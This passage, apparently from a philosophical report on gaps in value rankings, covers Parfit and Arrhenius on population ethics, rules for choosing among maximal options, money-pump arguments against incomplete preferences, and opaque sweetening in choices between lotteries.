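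Eckersley uses the word "uncertainty" for both theorems, and offers gaps and probabilities as alternatives for designers of AI systems. But gaps and probabilities express different beliefs, as in the case of Katie's holidays. Assigning a probability to the claim that Excellent is better than Threes presupposes that one complete ranking is correct, and someone who believes there is a gap denies this. Even a probability of 0.5 does not express a gap, and in Eckersley's formula it can stand for complete ignorance or for an apparent tie.

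The bound of 1/n also depends on completeness if a condition "fails" only when the ranking contradicts it. Someone certain of the critical-range view would assign zero probability to the ranking contradicting any of the four conditions, but would still have to be certain that Quality is not satisfied.

### Gaps from differences in size

Whether gaps are a good answer to the theorems depends on there being a reason to expect them where they would block the proofs. In a 2014 lecture, Parfit suggested that a difference in size itself makes populations harder to compare, a view he later dropped. Arrhenius (2016) examined this proposal in *Population Ethics and Different-Number-Based Imprecision*, and Parfit later wrote to Arrhenius that the criticism had made him change the published version.

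The four worlds show one weakness of the proposal. Mixed, Twos and Threes all contain 1,001N people, so a difference in size cannot produce a gap between them. Inequality Aversion and Egalitarian Dominance are unaffected, and Threes is better than Mixed. The gaps must therefore be in the comparisons covered by Dominance Addition and Quality, as they are on the critical-range view. Threes is then not better than Excellent, which avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but the proposal also can't support Parfit's claim that Excellent is better than Threes.

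### Gaps from conflicts of value

Arrhenius had urged Parfit to explain imprecision by conflicts between values instead, and Parfit did so in his published paper. The quality of the best things in life may conflict with equality or with the total amount of wellbeing. Such conflicts can arise when comparing populations of the same size, so they might produce a gap at Inequality Aversion.

Arrhenius nevertheless doubts that they help much. In Parfit's own example, N people fall from level 101 to 99 and a million times as many rise from 95 to 99. Parfit describes this as a loss of quality, but the best things in life may improve for everyone who rises, so total and average quality may go up. Or the good things may be the same in both worlds, with only the pains distributed more equally. It is not clear in either case that quality conflicts with equality or total wellbeing.

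His next objection concerns a world that Parfit called Roller-Coaster Z, where lives contain all the best things but also so much that is bad that they are barely worth living. Arrhenius imagines sixty splendid years followed by twenty years of horrible suffering. A series of small steps could lead from excellent lives to these without any loss of the best things in life, so a conflict between quality and quantity would produce no gaps along the way. Parfit might then accept that Roller-Coaster Z is better than a world of excellent lives, and reject only the version of the Repugnant Conclusion about drab lives. Arrhenius argues that he can't:

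1. Suppose some Roller-Coaster Z is better than a world of excellent lives.
2. Some drab lives are slightly better than the lives in this Roller-Coaster Z, although they are also barely worth living.
3. By Egalitarian Dominance, a world with the same number of these drab lives is better than Roller-Coaster Z.
4. By transitivity, the drab world is better than the world of excellent lives.

Denying step 2 would be strange. If the suffering in the roller-coaster lives slightly outweighed the good things, those lives would be worse than drab ones. A few extra happy days could make them barely worth living but still worse than some drab lives.

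Parfit might also say that the imprecision arises because Inequality Aversion sets great losses for a few people against small gains for many. Arrhenius answers with a condition he calls Non-Elitism. Under this condition, it is an improvement if one of the best-off people becomes slightly worse off and enough worse-off people rise to that person's new level, whoever else exists. Those who rise gain at least as much as that person loses.

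Inequality Aversion follows if we repeat such trades. Start with N people at level 101 and a vast number at level 1, and suppose for simplicity that one person's gain is always enough to make up for one person's loss. In the first round, the N people drop to 100 and another N rise from 1 to 100. In the second, these 2N people drop to 99 and 2N more rise from 1 to join them. After 99 rounds, 2⁹⁹ × N people are at level 2, about 6 × 10²⁹ times as many as started at 101. In each trade, the person who dropped lost no more than the person who rose gained.

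Anyone who rejects Inequality Aversion must therefore reject Non-Elitism at some step. Arrhenius is willing to suppose that there might be a gap when one person loses a level and another gains at least as much. But he finds it hard to believe that the gap would remain no matter how many people gained, which would make it greedy in Broome's sense.

Parfit's best reply is that every ranking fails one of Arrhenius's conditions, so failing Non-Elitism does not by itself refute a view, and we have to ask which failure is easiest to accept. With gaps, we can say that a large gain for many people does not make up for a slight loss to one person, without saying that the change is for the worse. Parfit could also answer Roller-Coaster Z by valuing excellent lives as wholes and not only the best things in them. Nobody who spends twenty years in horrible suffering has had an excellent life, so Roller-Coaster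 Z lacks something important even if it contains just as much friendship and art.

This reply to the roller-coaster case is plausible, but it does not explain why an unlimited number of larger gains should ever fail to outweigh a slight loss to one person. Thomas notes that Inequality Aversion is attractive partly because each large difference in wellbeing consists of finitely many small ones. Parfit would have to say that one of these small differences may matter in a categorically different way, which brings back the permissible thresholds of Hájek and Rabinowicz. Arrhenius points out that even if a gap here is easier to accept than the Repugnant Conclusion, some other condition may be easier still to give up.

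Dominance Addition is one place where Hájek and Rabinowicz might put their gaps, and Arrhenius and Stefánsson consider this option. Hájek and Rabinowicz could not simply say that adding people makes the world worse, because that would block the argument without gaps. They could say that some permissible rankings give great weight to the inequality that the new people bring. But Arrhenius and Stefánsson argue that the weight would have to be implausibly large, and that it would also affect comparisons between populations of the same size. One world might then not be worse than another even though everyone in the second is better off than anyone in the first. For example, a world with 1,001N people at level 0.5 might not be worse than Mixed, where nobody is below level 1. Egalitarian Dominance does not rule this out, because the people in Mixed are not equally well off, but the result is still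 hard to accept as a way of avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion.

### Theorems that allow gaps only between sizes

A more recent theorem starts from the axioms for choice under risk. Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024), in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, assume completeness only for populations of the same size. They also assume that the ranking of lotteries has an expected multi-utility representation and satisfies a principle called Personal Good. This principle applies when each possible person is as likely to exist in one lottery as in the other. If everyone's prospects are also the same in both, the lotteries are equally good. If some people's prospects are better in one lottery and everyone else's are the same, that lottery is better.

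These assumptions make each utility function in the set a sum over people. To see why, take two populations u and v, and a separate group of people w. One lottery gives an even chance of u together with w, or v alone. Another gives an even chance of u alone, or v together with w. Everyone has the same prospects in both, so the lotteries are equally good, and every function φ in the set must give them the same expected value:

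φ(u and w) + φ(v) = φ(u) + φ(v and w).

Adding w therefore makes the same difference to u as to v. Given some basic assumptions about populations of the same size, the only possible rankings are then those with a set of critical levels, possibly after rescaling each person's wellbeing. The set may be a single level, a range, or all the real numbers. In that last case, there is a gap between any two populations of different sizes.

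All these rankings satisfy Inequality Aversion and Egalitarian Dominance, so they must violate Quality or Dominance Addition. They cannot have gaps where Parfit wanted them. He would reply that completeness is no more plausible for comparing populations of the same size than for comparing the lives of a doctor and a writer.

Lederman and colleagues also show that the remaining gaps disappear if we add a version of Negative Dominance, according to which one lottery is better than another only if some outcome of the first is at least as good as some outcome of the second. Suppose everyone who exists is at level 3. In lottery p, there is an equal chance that Ann, Ben and Cath all exist or that only Ann does. In lottery q, there is an equal chance that only Ann and Ben exist or that only Ann and Cath do. In both lotteries, Ann is certain to exist and Ben and Cath each have a one-half chance of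 existing, so by Personal Good the lotteries are equally good. If we change p so that Ann is at level 3.1, p becomes better than q.

With critical levels from 0 to 5, however, neither outcome of p is at least as good as either outcome of q. The possible scores are:

| Outcome | V₀ | V₅ |
|---|---|---|
| p: Ann at 3.1, Ben and Cath at 3 | 9.1 | −5.9 |
| p: Ann alone at 3.1 | 3.1 | −1.9 |
| q: Ann and one other person, both at 3 | 6 | −4 |

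There is a gap between every outcome of p and every outcome of q, yet p is better than q. Negative Dominance forbids this combination. Lederman and colleagues prove that only a single critical level, which makes the ranking complete, meets all their conditions. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion using a principle about small improvements. Anyone who believes in gaps between populations will probably have to give up either Negative Dominance or Personal Good.

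## Choosing when no option is best, once and in sequence

Someone who accepts gaps in their ranking of outcomes still has to choose. The usual advice is to choose the best option, but there may not be one, even with only two options whose outcomes are certain.

### Optimal and maximal options

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished optimal options from maximal ones. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other available option, and maximal if no available option is better. Every optimal option is maximal. But if the only options are A+ (the slightly more successful writer's life) and B (the doctor's life), both are maximal and neither is optimal.

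A finite menu of options always has a maximal one. If you start with any option and keep moving to a better one, you can never return to an option you have left, because "better than" is transitive. You therefore eventually reach an option that nothing on the menu is better than. An infinite menu may have no maximal option. If you could choose any whole number of happy years, for example, there would always be a higher number, which would be better. But a maximal option must exist if the menu is compact, like all the amounts from zero to some limit, and the ranking has a finite multi-utility set of continuous functions. The sum of these functions is a continuous one-way function, so it reaches its highest value somewhere on the menu, and any option with that value is maximal.

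When a menu has an optimal option, all its maximal options are optimal. If x is optimal and y is maximal, then x is at least as good as y but not better, so the two are equally good and y is optimal too. Choosing a maximal option therefore follows the usual advice to choose an optimal one, provided an optimal one exists.

For this reason, gaps threaten rational choice less than they may seem to. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) conclude that cases like Parfit's three lives need not be a problem for rational choice, and arguably are one only if the ranking is complete. Someone whose ranking has gaps can choose either A+ or B from A, A+ and B. In a complete ranking, the same judgments would violate transitivity.

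Maximal options are more sensitive to small errors, though. Gorno and Rivello (2020), in *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences*, imagine a consumer, Ann, who ranks options by two functions, one that counts two goods equally and one that counts the second good double. She has £1, the first good costs £1 a unit, and the second costs a penny more. A whole unit of the first good is then maximal, because she can afford only about 0.99 units of the second, which the first function ranks lower. If the second good's price falls to £1, she can buy a whole unit of it, which is as good on the first function and twice as good on the second, so the first good is no longer maximal. Someone who gets a price wrong by a penny can therefore choose an option that is much worse on one function and better on none. With a single continuous utility function, a tiny error in the price would reduce her utility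 only slightly.

### Options that are best on no function

A stricter rule is to choose only an option that is best on at least one function in the set. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended a rule of this kind. To see how it differs, suppose that each option has two scores and that the functions are all the weighted sums, with weight w on the first score and 1 − w on the second:

| Option | Total | When it is best |
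|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4w | w is 1/2 or more |
| (0, 4) | 4(1 − w) | w is 1/2 or less |
| (1, 1) | 1 | never |

The third option is like the balanced life C in the earlier example. Neither alternative is better, but whatever the weight, one of them has a total of at least 2.

The same thing happens with a range of critical levels. Suppose the range is 0 to 5 and we can add nobody, three people at level 3, or ten people at level 4. At critical level c, these options add 0, 9 − 3c and 40 − 10c in value. Adding ten people is best if c is below 4, and adding nobody is best if c is above 4. Adding three people is never best, but it is maximal because it beats adding nobody when c is 0 (9 to 0) and beats adding ten when c is 5 (−6 to −10).

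The stricter rule is attractive here because everyone whose critical level is in the range would object to adding three people, even though they disagree about what to do instead. The objection is stronger if the critical level is vague, because on every sharpening some available option is better than adding three people. It is therefore true that a better option exists, even if it is indeterminate which one.

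One argument for the more permissive rule is that no available option is better than (1, 1). The stricter rule allows (1, 1) when the only alternative is (4, 0), since 1 is more than 4w if w is below 1/4, and also when the only alternative is (0, 4), but it forbids (1, 1) when both are available. By contrast, an option that is maximal against each of two alternatives is always maximal against both together.

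The stricter rule also needs more information than the ranking contains. The two scores alone represent the same ranking as all their weighted sums, but an option with scores of (3, 3) is best on an equal weighting and on neither score alone. If we also included a function equal to the lower score plus a hundredth of the two scores' sum, even (1, 1) would be best on one of the functions. Anyone who uses the stricter rule therefore has to explain why some functions belong in the set and others don't.

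The vagueness view can explain why a choice should need the support of at least one function, because on that view the functions are the acceptable sharpenings of "better". The parity view can also explain this if every permissible preference ranking is complete. If the options are incomparable, however, the functions only represent a ranking that itself has gaps. It is then hard to see why a choice should need the support of any one of them, so the permissive rule seems right.

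### Settling on one maximal option

Both rules often allow several options. The simplest way to settle on one is to pick arbitrarily or toss a coin. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) mentions Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser's distinction between picking and choosing, on which a person who is indifferent or faces a gap can only pick. He thinks that, when there is a gap, neither option is rationally permitted but neither is irrational. For the problems in this section, it matters only that neither is irrational.

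Tossing a coin seems a poor way to decide between two careers. Chang has proposed that when two options are on a par, a person can commit to one and thereby gain a new reason for it. Someone who commits to medicine then has a reason to become a doctor that another person with the same talents may lack. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), make a similar point about Sartre's student. If neither his mother nor the Free French has the stronger claim, he can decide partly by asking what kind of person he wants to be. More generally, they suggest that gaps in the ranking of options leave room for further criteria, such as which option fits best with one's earlier choices.

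If we apply a further criterion to one pair at a time, every option can lose to another. Suppose job A+ is better than job A, even allowing for its longer commute, while job B is neither better than, worse than nor equal to either. When two jobs are related in this way, we choose the one with the shorter commute. The commutes are 30 minutes for A+, 20 for B and 10 for A, so we would choose B over A+, A over B, and A+ over A. If we first remove every option that is not maximal, only A+ and B remain, and we choose B for its shorter commute. This solves the problem when all three jobs are available at once, but someone who receives the offers one at a time could still swap A+ for B and then B for A.

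### A money pump for gaps

This pair of swaps is the usual money pump against people whose rankings have gaps. There is a gap at each step, so you may accept both offers and end up with A although you could have kept A+. If A is just A+ with slightly less money, you have in effect paid for something you already had. Suppose the functions are security and creative satisfaction. The first swap improves security and the second improves creative satisfaction, but neither function ranks A above A+. The loss comes from using a different function for each swap, so requiring each choice to be best on some function would not prevent it.

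The pump differs from the one for cyclic preferences because nothing forces you to make every trade. You may stop at B, in which case you have lost nothing by your own ranking, and the other person has only exchanged one thing for another. Gustafsson therefore calls this pump non-forcing and thinks it would be a poor way to make money.

Handfield (2013), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, suggests that rational people avoid such losses by following a rule of thumb that they keep what they have when the alternatives are incommensurate with it. You would then refuse to swap A+ for B. But the rule can also make you miss an improvement. If you have A and could swap it for B, then swap B for A+, you will refuse the first swap and stay with A.

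### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

Gustafsson uses the pump in a more ambitious argument, which concludes that rational preferences have no gaps. He first argues that it is irrational to accept B in exchange for A+ if you know that the offer of A will follow:

1. It is irrational to make both swaps, because you end up with A when you could have kept A+.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational and your preferences and beliefs are not, at least one of the choices must be irrational.
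3. The second swap is not irrational. By then A+ is no longer available, and there is a gap between A and B.
4. So, if you make both swaps, the first is irrational.
5. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what you actually go on to do. So the first swap is irrational even if you then keep B.

This gives him a principle of precaution. If you can have something now, don't exchange it for a later choice in which you might take something worse and could not get anything better. The principle protects you from the simple pump, but Gustafsson then uses it to build a pump that does force you. Let A++ be slightly better than A+, and B+ slightly better than B. There is still a gap between any version of A and any version of B. You start with A++ and know that you will receive four offers, which end as soon as you accept one:

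| Offer | If you accept | If you refuse | What Gustafsson's principles imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A+ | you go to offer 2 | accept |
| 2 | A | you go to offer 3 | either |
| 3 | B+ | you go to offer 4 | accept |
| 4 | B | you keep A++ | either |

We work backwards from the last offer. There is a gap between B and A++, so you might accept offer 4. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave you with B, which is worse than B+, and could not get you anything better than B+. So you should accept offer 3. Offer 2 is then in effect a choice between A and B+, and you might take either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave you with A, which is worse than A+, and could not get you anything better than A+. So you accept offer 1 and end up with A+, although you could have kept A++ by refusing every offer.

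The argument also assumes that if two options are unranked and slightly worsening one leaves them unranked, so does slightly worsening the other. This holds for the four lives in the earlier example and seems a minor assumption. Most of the dispute is about the third step, which relies on a principle Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. On this principle, the rational status of your options depends only on what you can still reach, not on what you have passed up.

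Without that principle, the four offers are harmless. You can plan to refuse them all. When offer 4 arrives, you have already turned down B+, so you have a reason not to take B, and you keep A++. You would accept offer 1 only to guard against a later choice that you are free not to make. Gustafsson answers that his case for precaution doesn't depend on what you expect to do. Even if you are certain that you would keep A++ at offer 4, his argument applies unless it would be irrational to take B instead, and Separability implies that it would not be.

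Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that conclusions of this kind are not theorems, since money-pump arguments depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. *Money-Pump Arguments* states its assumptions unusually explicitly, so it is clear what a defender of gaps has to deny. The obvious candidate is Separability, which the online post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* also identifies as the critical assumption.

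Rabinowicz rejects the second step instead. As Gustafsson reports, he imagines someone who is undecided between two complete rankings, one with B above both versions of A and one with both versions of A above B. The first ranking supports the first swap and the second ranking supports the second swap, but neither supports making both, because both rank A+ above A. So the sequence is irrational even though neither choice in it is. Gustafsson replies that a ban on the sequence could not guide anyone, because it would not change what they should do at any moment. The reply works against someone who also accepts Separability, but not against someone who remembers the first swap when making the second.

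### Never take what is worse than something you turned down

Thornley proposes such a memory rule, under which you never settle on an option that is worse than one you previously turned down. If you have swapped A+ for B, you will then refuse A. The rule also handles a case from Peter Hammond where precaution doesn't help. Suppose you have to move to one of two cities. The first offers jobs A+ and B, and the second offers jobs B+ and A. Whichever city you choose, you might take a job that is worse than one in the other city. Under the rule, you will take A+ in the first city, because B is worse than the B+ you turned down, and B+ in the second, because A is worse than the A+ you turned down.

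Many people will object that past options should not matter. Suppose Mary and Tom both have job B, and each receives an offer of job A. Mary gave up A+ for B last year, while Tom has never had another offer. Under the rule, Tom may accept A but Mary may not, although they face the same two futures. Gustafsson compares Mary's lost opportunity to a sunk cost. People make the same mistake when they sit through a bad film because they have paid for the ticket, since they let something they can't change affect what they do next.

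But sunk costs are a problem because they lead people to choose something worse, such as staying at the cinema when leaving would be better. Mary doesn't rank job B below job A, and she uses her history only to settle a choice that her ranking leaves open. She could flip a coin instead, but that might leave her with less than she could have had, and following her history never does.

Gustafsson's objections to other ways of sticking to a plan don't apply to Mary either. He thinks that people who follow a plan against their present preferences are irrational, that people who change their preferences to fit the plan concede that their original preferences were defective, and that people who make themselves unable to depart from the plan no longer face the same decision. Mary does none of these things. She is closer to someone who follows a plan unless she prefers to depart from it. Gustafsson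 allows that this is compatible with Separability, as long as nobody claims that rationality requires it.

Mary can therefore avoid the pump without violating any of his principles, by having the habit of remembering. If rationality doesn't require the habit, however, someone without it could make two swaps that are irrational together although neither is irrational alone. A defender of gaps must either accept this, as Rabinowicz does, or reject Separability and say that rationality does require the habit. Either option seems easier to accept than the claim that one more favourable review must be able to settle the choice between medicine and writing.

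The rule needs a qualification. Suppose Mary's employer closes, so her only options are job A and unemployment, which is worse than A. Both are worse than the A+ she turned down, so the rule forbids both. She should instead first find the maximal options among those still available, and then exclude any that are worse than something she turned down, unless that would exclude them all. Job A is the only maximal option, so she takes it.

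Even with this qualification, the rule is based only on options you have already turned down. If you have A, and accepting B would let you swap B for A+, you can still refuse B and keep A, because you haven't yet turned down anything better than A. To avoid missing such improvements, you also have to consider which options each choice would open up later.

### Would filling the gaps be an improvement?

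Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that someone whose ranking has gaps would do better to fill them. Their example is a pair of friends, David and John (the two authors), who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Three of the toppings matter here:

| Topping | Utility for David | Utility for John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
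| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Together, the friends rank pepperoni above mushroom, but there is a gap between anchovy and each of the others. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract in which each friend gives up his veto with some probability. They choose the probabilities so that the friends get pepperoni more often, mushroom less often and anchovy as often as before.

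For example, suppose that on 60 evenings out of 100 the friends have a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other 40 they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. With the vetoes, they eat 60 mushroom pizzas and 40 anchovy. If they instead accept the swap on 40 of the 60 mushroom evenings and on all 40 anchovy evenings, they eat 20 mushroom pizzas, 40 anchovy and 40 pepperoni. David's total utility rises from 180 to 220 and John's from 160 to 200.

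Wentworth and Lorell claim that some contract of this kind is available whenever one outcome is better than another and there is a gap between each of them and a third. The small-improvement test detects this pattern. They also show that if a ranking of finitely many outcomes lacks this pattern, we can treat its gaps as ties and represent it with one utility function. They conclude that a chooser who can make commitments will tend to become a utility maximiser. Their argument assumes that both friends have the same beliefs about which offers are likely, and that every relevant swap has some chance of becoming available.

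In a comment on their post, Thornley objects that the loss comes from the veto rule, and that other rules are compatible with gaps. He proposes the Caprice Rule, which rules out a sequence of swaps if another available sequence leads to an outcome at least as good on every function and better on at least one. It allows an arbitrary choice among the rest. If the friends have mushroom and know that they can swap it for anchovy and then for pepperoni, the rule forbids them to keep mushroom. They may still stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni, so the gap between those two remains.

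Thornley adds that the argument faces a dilemma. Choosers who know about the later offer can use the Caprice Rule, while those who don't won't see that they have missed anything, so they have no reason to change. Missing the offer doesn't show that their preferences were at fault, just as failing to buy a winning lottery ticket wouldn't.

Thornley shows that even a designer who sets a short-sighted chooser's preferences in advance doesn't always gain by filling the gaps, the approach Wentworth and Lorell suggest. Suppose it is equally likely that choosing B would lead to an offer of A+ and that choosing A would lead to an offer of B+. A short-sighted chooser who takes A with probability p will miss an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. Filling the gap helps only if one kind of offer is more likely. If the chances are 60% and 40%, always choosing B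 reduces the probability of missing an improvement to 0.4, but teaching the chooser to look ahead would reduce it further.

Wentworth replies that a chooser who looks ahead may still not know which offers will come. Thornley answers that the chooser can then assign probabilities to the offers and apply the same rule to the resulting lotteries.

Thornley is right that gaps don't commit anyone to the veto rule. But the hundred evenings show that looking ahead within each evening is not enough. There is only one offer each evening, so the Caprice Rule allows the friends to accept or refuse it. If they accept half the offers of each kind, they eat 30 mushroom pizzas, 50 anchovy and 20 pepperoni. They could have had 10 mushroom, 50 anchovy and 40 pepperoni by accepting 50 of the 60 anchovy offers and all the pepperoni offers. Whenever they refuse some offers of each kind, they could replace some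 mushroom pizzas with pepperoni by accepting more of both. To avoid this loss, they have to treat all the evenings as one sequence and accept every offer of at least one kind. They will then behave as if they had filled one of their gaps.

This is a disadvantage of gaps when someone makes many small choices of the same kind and only the totals matter. It is less relevant to choosing a career, which most people do once or twice.

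A chooser can have no reason to fill a gap without having a reason to keep it. Wentworth points out that in Thornley's examples the chooser is indifferent to filling the gap, and Thornley agrees that this remains a problem for anyone who wants the gap to last.

### Choosing whole plans

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) develops the reply to Wentworth and Lorell into a set of theorems. Under its rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent first identifies the plans that are acceptable now, roughly the maximal ones, and then chooses any of these that was not worse than another of them at an earlier point. The second step only breaks ties, so it never requires the agent to choose against its preferences.

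Petersen proves that, when outcomes are certain, a chooser who follows this rule always ends up with something that was maximal at the start, whether they make a new plan at every step or work backwards from predictions of their own later choices. The ordinary rule of choosing maximal options would not guarantee this for the second kind of chooser. The ranking need not be transitive, as long as no chain of options, each at least as good as the next, ends in one that is better than the first. Similar results hold under risk, given some further conditions. The theorems therefore refute the claim that a chooser must fill gaps in the ranking to avoid losses. They don't show that rationality requires anyone to follow Petersen's rule, so they don't settle the dispute with Gustafsson about Separability.

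Another worry is that the rule will gradually fill the gaps in your ranking. Suppose you choose B over A+ and later receive an unexpected offer of A. You will refuse, as if you ranked B above A. Petersen calls this effect trammelling. He proves that, if there is no risk, it never occurs when the only surprises are new routes to outcomes you already knew about. When surprises can include new outcomes, he proves that trammelling is limited if the outcomes divide into classes, where any two outcomes in the same class are ranked and any two in different classes are not. The choice between the best members of the classes then always remains arbitrary.

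That condition is restrictive. The four lives meet it, with the writers in one class and the doctors in the other. But if we add an outstanding life that is better than all four, it is ranked against both A and B, which are not ranked against each other, so the lives can no longer be divided into such classes. Most of the gaps in this report also fail the condition, because a large enough improvement to one outcome would make it better than the other. Petersen's limit on trammelling therefore doesn't apply to them, although his results about avoiding losses do.

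Wentworth, in a comment on Petersen's post, objects that the rule fills the gaps at the start, because the chooser somehow selects one plan and then acts as if it had a complete ranking that favours that plan. Petersen compares this to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it prefers hay. If it faced the same choice again, it might go to the water. Petersen cares about how many plans were acceptable at the start, and following one of them doesn't change that number.

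Both of them are partly right. Every maximal outcome comes out highest on some one-way function, so any single plan is consistent with a complete ranking, and Wentworth can't tell from the mule's walk whether its ranking had a gap. But a complete ranking that puts hay first would make the mule choose hay every time, and one that makes the two options equal would make it choose hay as soon as the bale had one extra straw. Neither describes a mule that might go either way and still would if the bale were slightly bigger. It is enough that several plans were acceptable for someone who believes in gaps because they describe the value of outcomes correctly. It isn't enough for someone who wants a chooser never to go out of its way to get one outcome instead of another, because a mule that has picked the hay may push aside whatever stands between it and the bale.

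## Choosing between lotteries when outcomes are unranked

A gap between two outcomes does not settle how lotteries over them compare. In 2010 the philosopher Caspar Hare described a case that still divides people who believe in gaps. Suppose that a fair coin will decide your career, and you can choose between two lotteries over the writers' and doctors' lives from the earlier example:

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
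|---|---|---|
| Plain | A, a fairly successful writer | B, a doctor |
| Sweetened | B+, a doctor with a slightly better post | A+, a slightly more successful writer |

Each lottery gives you an even chance of writing or medicine, and Sweetened offers a better version of each career. But if the coin lands heads, you get B+ where Plain would have given you A, and if it lands tails, you get A+ instead of B. In both cases, neither life is better than the other. So you can be certain before the toss that Sweetened won't give you a better life than Plain would have. Philosophers call this opaque sweetening.

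Stochastic dominance favours Sweetened. One lottery stochastically dominates another if we can split both into equally likely parts and pair the parts so that the dominant lottery's outcome is at least as good in every pair and better in at least one. Here we pair A+ with A and B+ with B. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend the principle that a dominant lottery is always better. They think only the probabilities of the outcomes should matter, not which side of the coin brings which outcome.

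Under the usual definition of stochastic dominance, one lottery is better than another if, for every outcome in either lottery, it gives at least as great a chance of something at least as good, and for some outcome it gives a greater chance. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, agrees with Jeffrey Russell that this definition goes wrong when some outcomes are unranked. Suppose x is better than both z and w, which are unranked against each other, and y is unranked against all three. The definition then makes an even chance of x or y better than an even chance of z or w, although y is not better than either z or w.

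Hare also argued for Sweetened from a weaker principle. His argument adds a third lottery, Swapped, which gives A+ on heads and B+ on tails. Swapped is better than Plain whichever way the coin lands. Sweetened differs from Swapped only in which side of the coin brings which career, and nobody has a reason to care about that. So Sweetened is better than Plain too.

### The case for taking either

Hare contrasted this with a principle he called Recognition, under which you may take either of two options if there is no state in which you would prefer the outcome of one to the outcome of the other. Hare eventually rejected Recognition, but Miriam Schoenfield defended a version of it in 2014, as did Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield.

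One argument for Recognition is that if you knew how the coin would land, and still ranked the four lives as you do now, you would not prefer Sweetened. Since you already know this, it seems you may adopt the same attitude now. Schoenfield argues from the purpose of rational choice. She thinks we care about achieving value, and that a rule requiring Sweetened makes us choose something we are certain will bring no improvement. She calls this an "expected-value fetish".

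Ralf Bader replied to Schoenfield that stochastic dominance alone requires choosing Sweetened. Stochastic dominance is part of most theories of risk, including those on which it is reasonable to be very cautious, so someone can choose Sweetened without caring about expected value.

Wlodek Rabinowicz, and also Francis and Gustafsson, point out a problem with deferring to your informed self. Suppose one lottery gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. Your informed self would not be indifferent between them, but you should be. Restricting deference to attitudes that bear directly on what to choose doesn't solve the problem. If you can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet, your informed self would certainly prefer one of the bets to not betting, but you should not bet at bad odds. A defender of Recognition therefore has to explain why we should defer to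 a lack of preference in particular.

Schoenfield's argument is harder to answer, because choosing well under risk surely has something to do with getting better outcomes. Francis and Gustafsson consider what this could mean. We might count a state in favour of a lottery when its outcome there is better, count it against when its outcome is worse, and count it as neutral when there is a gap. But then a lottery that is better in some state and worse in none would always be better overall, and this stronger principle leads to a cycle:

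| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A+ | B | A |
| G₂ | A | A+ | B |
| G₃ | B | A | A+ |

If the states are equally likely, all three lotteries give the same chances of the same lives. But G₁ is better than G₂ in state 1, and there are gaps in the other two states, so the stronger principle makes G₁ better than G₂. Likewise, G₂ is better than G₃ because of state 2, and G₃ is better than G₁ because of state 3. Bader published a similar example in 2018, but Francis and Gustafsson found that it did not quite produce a cycle.

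Ryan Doody avoids the cycle by claiming only that you *may* choose a lottery that is sometimes better and never worse. Francis and Gustafsson answer that his reasons for the permission would equally support the requirement. The permission also leads to strange results of its own. Lederman discusses a principle, which he traces to Doody's work, that you may turn down a lottery that is better in no state and worse in states with a total probability above one half. To see how this can conflict with stochastic dominance, let A₁ to A₄ be writers' lives, each slightly better than the last and all unranked against B:

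| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ | A₄ | B |
| Shifted | B | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ | A₄ |

If the states are equally likely, both lotteries give the same chances of the same lives. If every life in Shifted is then improved by less than the difference between neighbouring writers, Shifted stochastically dominates Original, even though it is not better in any state and is worse in three of the five.

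In the two states with gaps, Shifted replaces A₁ with B (state 1) and B with A₄ (state 5). Together, these changes replace A₁ with A₄, a gain of three steps, which is enough to cancel the three losses in the middle. Treating each gap as neutral hides this gain and makes the case look bad for stochastic dominance.

Francis and Gustafsson therefore suggest counting the considerations behind the ranking instead of the overall verdicts. In Hare's case, using the earlier scores, Sweetened gives 31 more points of security than Plain on heads and 29 fewer of creative satisfaction. On tails, it gives 29 fewer points of security and 31 more of creative satisfaction. Since the two states are equally likely, Sweetened gives an average of one more point of each. Schoenfield could object that only one side of the coin will come up, so the advantage on the other side will benefit nobody. But that is true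 of every gamble, including those whose outcomes are all ranked, and we still weigh what would happen in each state.

### An argument from the Sure-Thing Principle

Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly against Recognition. Their main premise is Leonard Savage's Sure-Thing Principle, on which we can ignore any states where two lotteries have the same outcome when we compare them. Call two outcomes X and Y swappable if you are indifferent between getting X on heads and Y on tails, and getting Y on heads and X on tails, for any fair coin. Suppose that X and Y are swappable, and so are Y and Z. Then compare four lotteries over three equally likely states:

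| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F₁ | X | Z | Y |
| F₂ | Y | Z | X |
| F₃ | Z | Y | X |
| F₄ | Z | X | Y |

1. F₁ and F₂ agree in state 2, and otherwise only swap X and Y. By the Sure-Thing Principle, you should be indifferent between them.
2. F₂ and F₃ agree in state 3 and only swap Y and Z, while F₃ and F₄ agree in state 1 and only swap X and Y. You should be indifferent within each of these pairs as well.
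3. By transitivity, you should be indifferent between F₁ and F₄. They agree in state 3 and otherwise swap X and Z, so X and Z are swappable.

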